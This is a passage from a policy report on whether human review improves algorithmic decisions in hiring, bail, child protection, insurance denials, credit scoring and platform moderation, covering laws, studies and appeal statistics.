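| Illinois HB 3773 | Ban AI that discriminates in employment, and require notice of its use | In force since January 2026 |

Colorado also passed a broad law in 2024 that covered hiring, but postponed its effective date. Only one of the four bills in the table became law, and it does not require a person to make any decisions.

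California's bill came closest to a human-decision rule. An employer that relied mainly on software to discipline someone would have needed a human reviewer to gather and consider other information, such as managers' evaluations. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill was too broad and would require notice even for harmless tools. He wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked.

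His objection applied better to the notices than to the rule on dismissals. A restaurant shouldn't have to send a formal notice because it uses a scheduling app. But a rule requiring someone to check the facts before a cook is fired is hard to call unfocused, and most employers would say they already do this. The privacy regulations may not provide these protections, since they exempt many employers.

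Unions have sometimes won limits by contract that legislatures would not give them. The Teamsters' national agreement with UPS generally bars the company from firing a driver based solely on GPS tracking data, except for dishonesty. If the tracker showed a truck parked for 40 minutes on a residential street, a manager would have to find out more before firing the driver, who might have been helping a customer who had fallen on the ice.

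Spain's national agreement for bank employees, signed in 2021, gives workers a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables, unless the law allows it, and lets them ask for a person designated by the bank to intervene. The right resembles the GDPR's, but a union can raise it in ordinary labor negotiations without waiting for a data protection authority to act.

The advantage of a union contract over a supplier's policy or a company's pledge is that the people it protects helped to write it and can enforce it. A shop steward can ask to see a dismissed driver's file and bring a grievance. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and job applicants, whom software sorts most heavily, usually have no union to bargain for them.

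### What it costs to keep a person in the decision

Reading 288 files at five minutes each would take the property company 24 hours. If the leasing agent costs $30 an hour, reading a month's applications would cost $720. This isn't much for a landlord with 2,000 apartments, but nobody in the company gains from spending it.

The insurer's incentives are different because its clinicians are expensive and its denials save money. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends ten minutes on a case, each denial costs $25 to review, while an automated approval costs almost nothing. The California law therefore makes a denial slightly more expensive to process than an approval, which may discourage a few denials of cheap treatments but won't discourage denial of an $8,000 one. If the physician spends only ten seconds on the case, the review costs about 40 cents, so a careless review saves the insurer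 nearly as much as no review would.

Liability can give companies a reason to spend more on checking algorithmic decisions if a court is likely to hold someone responsible. One discrimination suit can cost a landlord more than decades of reading applications carefully. But an employer may expect its software supplier to share the blame, which is at issue in the lawsuit against Workday, while the supplier's usage policy will put responsibility on the employer. Each may then spend less on checking than if it expected to pay alone.

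Concern for reputation limits companies mainly where the public can see what they do. IBM gave up facial recognition during the 2020 protests over police violence, when selling it was embarrassing. A company that leaves applications unread is embarrassed only if a journalist or regulator finds out, so it can usually protect its reputation just as well by publishing a principle as by having employees spend 24 hours reading applications.

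Suppliers are also tempted to leave their usage policies unenforced, because enforcing one means losing a paying customer, who can move to a competitor with looser wording. Anthropic kept two of its limits and says that the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA. The Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other suppliers will have noticed the losses, and few would risk anything like them to enforce a policy against a landlord who never opened the files.

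## Whether human review improves decisions

Canada's directive, California's insurance law and the usage policies of large AI suppliers all require people to check some of what software produces, mostly on the assumption that checking improves decisions. Researchers have tested this assumption on bankers, judges and social workers, with mixed results.

Some studies compare people working alone with people assisted by software, which tests whether the software helps. Others compare software working alone with software whose output a person can change, which tests whether human review helps. The two comparisons are easy to confuse, and most of the encouraging results come from the first.

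### What a reviewer needs

Besides authority, competence, information and time, a reviewer needs to be able to disagree with the software without being punished. Most rules omit this condition, though the EU's Platform Work Directive includes it.

Reviewers need skill, information, time and the freedom to disagree with the program, and if one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. Suppose a caseworker reviews a program's decisions on food aid. If her screen shows only a score and the word "refuse", she can't discover that the software misread a wage, however skilled she is. If she has the pay stub but must clear 60 files an hour, she probably won't open it. And if her supervisor asks her to justify every change but never an approval, she will learn to approve when in doubt.

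Pressure to agree can also come from outside the institution. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that judges changed their decisions even though the underlying risk predictions had stayed the same. The results fit the idea that judges have less to fear from a defendant's later crime if they followed a recommendation, and by the same logic more to fear if they released the defendant against one.

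Elections seem to increase that fear. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterward. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny led judges to follow the recommendations more often without noticeably improving their accuracy.

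### When review lowers the error rate

Even a reviewer with everything she needs will sometimes change a correct decision. Whether review helps overall therefore depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that she spoils. After review, the remaining errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

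error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

This is lower than *e* only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which means she must correct more decisions than she spoils.

Suppose a caseworker corrects 40 percent of the wrong outputs she sees and spoils only 3 percent of the right ones. That sounds like a good reviewer. For 10,000 files, her effect depends on how accurate the software already was:

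| System's error rate | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 297 | 3.57% |
| 5% | 200 | 285 | 5.85% |
| 7% | 280 | 279 | 6.99% |
| 20% | 800 | 240 | 14.40% |

The reviewer is very useful when the software is wrong 20 percent of the time, but harmful when it is wrong 5 percent of the time. The break-even error rate is *f* / (*d* + *f*), or about 7 percent, where *d* is the share of wrong outputs she corrects and *f* is the share of right outputs she spoils. Below that rate, the software produces so many right outputs that she spoils more of them than she corrects wrong ones.

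If software improves but a reviewer keeps correcting mistakes and spoiling right outputs at the same rates, she will eventually do more harm than good. When the software has an error rate of 1 percent and she corrects 40 percent of its mistakes, review becomes harmful if she spoils more than about 4 in every 1,000 right outputs. She might also find it harder to keep correcting 40 percent, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be less obvious and someone who has just read 99 correct files expects the next one to be correct too. She may also learn to trust the software and change fewer outputs, in which case she would spoil fewer right ones as well as correct fewer mistakes. If she ends up approving everything, the agency pays for her review but the error rate stays at 1 percent.

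An agency can often reduce mistakes by choosing which files a caseworker reviews. Suppose the software makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 files, and 300 of them are among the 1,000 outputs it is least confident about. If the caseworker reviews only those 1,000, she corrects 120 mistakes and makes 21 correct outputs wrong, so the total falls from 500 to 401. If she reviewed all 10,000 at the same rates, the total would rise to 585. But when she reviews only the 1,000, nobody checks the other 200 wrong outputs, and those applicants have to rely on an appeal.

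The formula counts all mistakes equally, but wrongly refusing a family food aid is worse than wrongly paying one for a month. If the caseworker reviews only refusals, each correct reversal gives aid to an eligible family and each mistaken reversal gives it to an ineligible one. A legislature could reasonably accept three mistaken reversals to get two correct ones.

It also treats each file separately. A caseworker who notices the same misread wage in 30 files can have the software fixed, which prevents errors in files she will never see. A reviewer of Robodebt notices might have done the most good by reporting that the averaging rule was wrong.

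Finally, *d* and *f* are meaningful only when a decision has a right answer, so the arithmetic can't determine who should decide whether a church forgives a tenant's rent.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, lowers the share of errors that reviewers correct. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known collection of evidence on it. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" involvement. He concluded that the great majority of research gave little reason to think people could provide the oversight these policies required.

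Automation bias causes two kinds of mistakes: people fail to act because the system raised no alert, or they follow bad advice even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged about three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. Studies that Green cites found that the bias persists despite training and even explicit instructions to verify the output.

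Explanations do not reliably help either. In some experiments, they made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, despite receiving an explanation of the algorithm and working with it for several rounds.

Green also points out that an agency usually adopts software because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, especially if the method behind it is obscure.

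People also often ignore good advice from algorithms, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. It increases the share of correct outputs that reviewers replace with wrong decisions. In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's research center found more algorithm aversion than automation bias.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues showed each professional 12 pairs of real people who had earlier taken a sums test or played a game of trust. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to, and earned more if that person had performed well. About a third had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and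 favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. People were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

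Still, this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favor women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic model. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality. Reviewers therefore passed on some of the generic model's bias and overrode some of the fair model's advice to suit their own preferences.

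The choices were artificial, since hiring someone for a five-minute sums test is unlike hiring a colleague. The generic models were also more accurate than the fair ones, by the researchers' measure, so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow the generic models' advice. But real employers have the same incentive, and in follow-up interviews participants said they would put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the models. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends such guidance, continuous monitoring, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases.

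That last recommendation seems the most promising. Telling a recruiter that she overrides the software twice as often when it recommends a foreigner gives her something specific to correct, unlike a general warning that AI can be biased.

### People, software and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people, AI and the combination on the same task. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

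The average combines two opposite effects. Combining a person with an AI beat both alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, so this is close to a test of human review.

One experiment in the analysis shows how much depends on the reviewer. The same design, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time, produced opposite results in two tasks:

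| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The software's error rate was 27 percent in both tasks, but human involvement raised it to 31 percent for hotel reviews and cut it to 10 percent for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI. An institution therefore can't decide whether to require review from its software's error rate alone.

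Those experiments mostly predate capable language models. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. As of October 26, 2026, it combined 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and the combination again did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. That shortfall is slightly larger than in the older analysis, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks differ, so this doesn't show that people have become worse partners for AI.

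The second result is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and excluding 8 outliers shrank the gap to 0.20. Many of the tasks have little to do with judging people. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so most of the models tested were probably well behind those on sale in late 2026. If newer models are more accurate alone, human reviewers will probably find it harder to improve on them, but only new experiments can show whether that is happening.

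Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company separately rechecked 30. Its decisions matched 90 percent of the initial screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions based on full papers. The disagreements at the later stage arose where it couldn't get the full text. The researchers had more than 15,000 records to screen, so they checked samples, and an agency with 15,000 applications could do the same.

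In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. The finding is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, but it makes sense. A benefits office could have software extract the income figures and have a caseworker judge whether a family's circumstances are exceptional. The caseworker would then spend her time on a question she may answer better than the software, instead of rechecking its arithmetic.

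### Bail judges and child protection teams

Bail hearings are a harder test of human review than laboratory experiments, in which tasks are well defined and participants lose little if they are wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

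NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) examines decisions made from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The researchers estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Misconduct before trial was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than the estimate for the algorithm.

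The judges had information that the algorithm lacked, including details of the current charges and of defendants' mental health, but most apparently used it badly. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony, the weaker judges released fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw next, even though these defendants were no more dangerous than earlier ones.

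The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were similar to the rest in politics and experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on facts the algorithm did not consider, such as drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. So a skilled reviewer can improve on a good algorithm, but if an institution gives everyone the same power to override it, most overrides will come from people who lack that skill.

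Judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct. A judge may release a father so that he doesn't lose his job, even if he is somewhat likely to miss a hearing. That is a legitimate reason to accept a higher misconduct rate, but it doesn't explain why an unrelated case should affect her decision about the next defendant.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a more encouraging example, a randomized trial involving 4,681 children reported to an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers had to decide, usually within minutes, which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the chance of a child entering foster care within two years. The software made no recommendation, and the workers could ignore the score.

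Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams could see the score. The teams got better at recognizing which children were in danger. The share of families they investigated stayed at about 30 percent, and they didn't simply choose the highest scores. Their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on who lived in the home and what had recently changed.

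The division of work probably helped. The software summarized years of old records, while only the workers knew what the caller had just alleged. The gains came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

This is strong evidence that the score was useful. The evidence for keeping the workers is weaker, because the law did not let the researchers test the algorithm alone. They simulated it instead, assuming that it would select the 30 percent of children with the highest scores for investigation. Even with assumptions that favored the algorithm, the teams did slightly better at preventing harm under realistic conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simulation gave clearer evidence that keeping the workers made decisions fairer. The algorithm alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children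 for investigation than workers without the tool did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children.

Several differences might explain why the social workers did better with a score than most judges did with a recommendation. The social workers worked in groups, had a number to interpret instead of an instruction to accept or reject, and perhaps worried less about being blamed for a single bad outcome. The studies also measured different things, so none of these explanations is certain. But an agency could try the less expensive changes they suggest, such as having two caseworkers discuss each disputed refusal.

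### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Human review at the insurer Cigna could hardly have improved decisions. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. If it was not, the program sent the claim to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

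One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Reviewing them at 1.2 seconds each would take about 40 hours, while spending five minutes on each would have required some 30 doctors working full time over the same two months.

These reviewers were physicians, so they were competent, and they apparently had the authority to approve a claim, but they lacked the information and time to find a reason to. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. In the formula, both *d* and *f* were probably close to zero, so the decisions were about as good as the list.

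The list was sometimes wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the records and found the test justified. Cigna estimated in internal documents that only 5 percent of patients would appeal such a denial, so it could expect appeals to reveal few of its mistakes.

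Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was built to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that denials never kept anyone from getting care because they came after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Paying a doctor to study every $350 claim may cost more than it saves, which is a partial defense of the system. Cigna had previously avoided that expense by paying many small claims without review, which also kept costs low for patients.

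A lawsuit over the practice is continuing in federal court in California. The judge has narrowed the case and found that three of the named plaintiffs lacked standing, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides had proposed that the remaining plaintiffs request class certification on October 29, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

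### A screening trial in Sweden

Doctors working with software can also do much better than doctors alone. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram in one group for the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, as is standard in Sweden.

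Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and there was no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though that difference was not statistically significant. In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent.

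Radiologists working with AI had nearly all the conditions for careful review that Cigna's doctors lacked. They looked at the scans themselves and had time to do so because the software had reduced their routine work. A biopsy could later show whether a woman they had called back had cancer, and nobody had a reason to prefer a quick "no". The Swedish program used the software to decide which scans would benefit most from a second radiologist, much as an agency could send only its doubtful files to a caseworker.

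The trial is excellent evidence for adopting AI in breast screening, but only indirect evidence for requiring a human to confirm its output. It compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and no group received a reading from the software alone. The result therefore can't show how many cancers the radiologists caught that the software would have missed, or how many false alarms they prevented. The trial also provides little evidence about radiologists' own skill after ten years of using AI, which is a concern because Polish colonoscopists' skills declined within months.

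### Should institutions have to prove that review works?

Lawmakers are still enthusiastic about human review. The EU's data protection supervisor notes that people increasingly regard it as a necessary safeguard (EDPS, 2025). Green thinks this enthusiasm does harm, because officials accept poor algorithms they would otherwise reject if someone is supposed to be checking them. Human review also makes it easy to blame the reviewer when things go wrong.

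He illustrates the problem with a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing defendants. The court warned that the score could be inaccurate and relied on judges to use it with discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

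Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written case that the algorithm is suitable for them and evidence that the proposed reviewers can oversee it. The agency would test this oversight first with ordinary volunteers and then with its own staff, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring overrides. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) similarly argues that nobody should rely on human oversight that fails such tests.

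An agency could test its reviewers fairly cheaply. Airports sometimes add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens to see whether guards notice them. A benefits agency could similarly mix 400 invented files into its reviewers' ordinary work, 100 with wrong outputs and 300 with right ones. If the reviewers corrected 40 of the wrong outputs and spoiled 9 of the right ones, *d* would be 40 percent and *f* 3 percent. If the software is wrong 5 percent of the time, review with that *d* helps slightly when *f* is 2 percent but does more harm than good when *f* is 3 percent. Three hundred files are too few to distinguish reliably between those two rates, but a large agency could easily use more.

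One objection to Green's proposal is that it holds software to a higher standard than people. While an agency spends two years gathering evidence, its staff keep deciding cases with an error rate that nobody has measured. A fairer test would measure their error rate too, which would show whether the software was worth buying.

Preliminary tests may also mislead. Green suggests starting with volunteers on online platforms because they are quick and cheap to recruit, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited this way tend to benefit less from AI than other participants. An agency that relied only on such tests could reject a system that would have helped its experienced staff. The child protection trial is better evidence because real workers made real decisions, but it took years and required access to hospital records. A parish with 60 aid applications a year can't run a similar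 trial and would have to rely on tests by larger institutions.

Laws that require human review can prevent researchers from testing the algorithm alone, as Grimon and Mills found, even though that would be the most useful test. A legislature could fix this by letting agencies record the software's unreviewed output, without acting on it, and compare it with their final decisions, as long as an auditor later checks a sample of both.

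These are reasons to adapt Green's proposal to the size of the institution and the type of decision, but his main point still holds. An institution that defends a system by saying a person checks every result is making a factual claim about that person and should have evidence for it. This matters most for large programs whose mistakes an auditor can identify. A church might have a pastor decide whether to forgive rent because it thinks he owes the tenant a hearing. In that case it isn't claiming that he makes fewer mistakes, so it needs much less evidence.

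When review fails the test, the right response is less clear. If people don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it rather than simply let it run alone. That is right when the software is wrong 20 percent of the time and reviewers catch almost none of its errors. But review can also fail because the software is better than the reviewers, as in the case where review raises the error rate from 5 percent to 5.85 percent. Green allows for mostly automated decisions when an algorithm is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion, and he accepts that too much human involvement could then make decisions worse.

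An agency in that position could take its caseworkers off routine files and have them review the doubtful ones, audit a random sample of the rest and hear appeals. In many places, the legislature would first have to change the law, and few politicians would want to defend a vote to remove human reviewers from food aid decisions, even if the change meant that fewer families went without aid.

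## Notice, explanation and appeal

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she couldn't afford it. The customer, called CK in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), spent more than five years in disputes over how the credit firm had reached that result.

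After a fully automated refusal, an appeal is usually the applicant's first chance to have a person consider her case. To use it well, she has to find out that software was involved and what it got wrong, then reach someone who can change the result in time to help her.

### Learning that software was involved

A company that makes decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences of those decisions. People can also ask for this information. But CK was dealing with a phone company while another firm produced the score, and few people read the privacy notice of a firm they have never dealt with.

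The duty also depends on whether the decision was solely automated. An employer that believes its recruiters were meaningfully involved may say nothing about the ranking software, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know the software exists can hardly dispute that belief.

The 2023 text of Canada's federal directive, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, requires no notice for level I systems. From level II, departments must give plain-language notice wherever they offer the service, whether online, by phone, by mail or in person, even when a system makes only part of a decision. At levels III and IV, they must also publish a description of the system.

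In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets seven minimum practices. They include human review and appeal where appropriate, but none requires an agency to tell a refused applicant that AI was involved. Agencies may extend an existing appeals process to cover AI. This is sensible, because someone wrongly refused a benefit needs an appeal whether a person or software made the mistake. But applicants can argue their case better if they know that software read their pay stubs, for example.

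The refusal letter is the obvious place to tell an applicant what the software recorded about her. If a warehouse worker earns $1,180 a month and the letter says that software recorded her income as $1,780, she can see the mistake at once. A parish that uses software to sort requests for aid could easily add such a sentence to its letters.

### Getting a reason

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind her assessment. The company went to court and argued that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the city of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, to make the company comply. The city refused because it thought the company had told her enough, although the company had given her no more information since the ruling. She challenged the refusal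 in a Vienna court, which asked the EU's top court what an explanation must contain.

Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that suggested very good credit, although she had lost the contract because of a result that suggested the opposite. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also thought the company should give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

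On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex the system is, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people could not follow either one. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

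For example, the company might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of five months. That is more useful to most people than a formula. But if the model has 200 inputs, many such statements could be true, and the company could choose the least embarrassing one. CK also wouldn't learn whether the length of time at her address should have mattered.

A company that claims a trade secret must now give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR rules this out.

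This is an improvement because someone outside the company can now compare the explanation with the system. In CK's case, that comparison might have exposed the contradiction between the two scores much earlier. But nobody makes the comparison unless an applicant starts a dispute, and very few people would do that over a €10 phone plan. The ruling also covers only decisions that meet Article 22's threshold.

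Canada deals with secrecy when it buys the software. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires the government to keep a right to examine and test proprietary systems for audits, investigations and court cases, and to let outsiders do so. The government must also explain more as the impact level rises. At level I, a department need only publish a general explanation of common results. From level II up, it must give each person it refuses a benefit or service a meaningful explanation and tell them how they can challenge the decision. Under that rule, CK would have received reasons with the refusal, without having to ask, but the directive doesn't apply to phone companies. The US memo has no comparable duty to explain individual decisions, though other American laws often require reasons.

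### Reaching a person who can change the result

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorizes the automation instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

The article sets no standard for how thorough the intervention must be. An employee who merely confirms that the computer copied the score correctly has arguably intervened, even though she hasn't reconsidered the decision. The problem is worse when one company produces the score and another acts on it. Dun & Bradstreet could recheck CK's score, but only the phone company could offer her a contract.

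Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle complaints from people whose posts or accounts they remove or restrict, and to send them reasoned decisions. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, platforms must make these decisions under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Platforms may therefore use software alone to remove a post, but not to dismiss a complaint about the removal.

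It is less clear whether a person has to read each complaint. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that human supervision of the whole system is enough, because the law's preamble calls for human review of complaint "systems". They would have well-paid experts study representative samples and keep individual human appeals for serious cases, such as the loss of an entire account. They think that requiring people to read every complaint would lead to more overworked moderators who approve whatever the software did.

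Their proposal might well produce better moderation, but it fits the wording of Article 20 less well than they suggest, because the article applies its ban on purely automated means to "decisions". Having employees read every complaint is also more feasible than it sounds. Large platforms reported outcomes for about 45 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Reading them in that time would take fewer than 1,000 full-time employees at one minute per complaint, and between 4,000 and 5,000 at five minutes. According to Griffin and Stallman, Facebook alone has 15,000 moderators. It would be harder to give those employees the time and training to disagree with the software.

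### Correcting the data and getting a remedy

The GDPR lets people see the data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. This works well for a misspelled name or a misread wage but badly for a prediction, because CK could not prove that she would pay her phone bill the following year. Correcting the data also doesn't reopen the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet had fixed an error in her file, the phone company could still have let its refusal stand.

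A right to contest a decision is weaker than a right to a new one. The GDPR allows people to sue and to claim compensation for harm, but Article 22 doesn't specify when a company must change its decision. The Digital Services Act requires a platform to reverse its decision without undue delay if a complaint gives sufficient grounds for thinking the platform was wrong. Canada's directive only requires departments to tell people about any existing ways to challenge a decision.

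CK's 2025 victory strengthened her claim to an explanation but did not get her the phone contract, which was not at issue in the case.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Some of the best figures on how appeals work come from American health insurance. They include denials that people made without software, so they don't measure how accurate algorithms are.

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling plans on the federal website HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed about 263,000. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these private plans for older and disabled people denied 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance. The HHS Office of Inspector General's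 *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examines requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, usually after a hospital stay. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* describes a companion report on two kinds of specialized hospital.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
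| HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage advance approvals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly | KFF |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | About a third | 36% | Henry |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | About a third | 43% | Henry |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, which are for 2025 and cover only the largest insurers. Appeals succeeded 67 percent of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans for people with low incomes and 43 percent in plans sold on HealthCare.gov. The apparent fall in the Medicare Advantage rate may not be real, because KFF calculated the two years differently. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

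Complaining is much easier on European platforms, and far more people do it. Users challenged 165 million moderation decisions in about two years and won 30 percent of those complaints, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* combines the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the complaints with a known outcome.

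Users whose complaints fail can go to an independent dispute body, but Maynard counts only 14,989 such disputes in those six months, or about one for every 3,000 complaints. Platforms lost 85.5 percent of those that were decided. Much of that figure probably reflects cases in which nobody saw the disputed post, so it is not a reliable measure of the platforms' work.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how this happens. The center, one of these dispute bodies, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72 percent of them, the platform did not supply the content and the center ruled for the user by default. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Including the defaults, users won 88 percent of the decisions.

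People who had lost an entire account fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the center received the relevant content and ruled on it in fewer than 150. The rest could get at most a default ruling. A user who wins by default can still remain locked out, because the center's decisions aren't binding. Platforms also don't consistently report whether they follow them.

### Why success rates don't reveal the error rate

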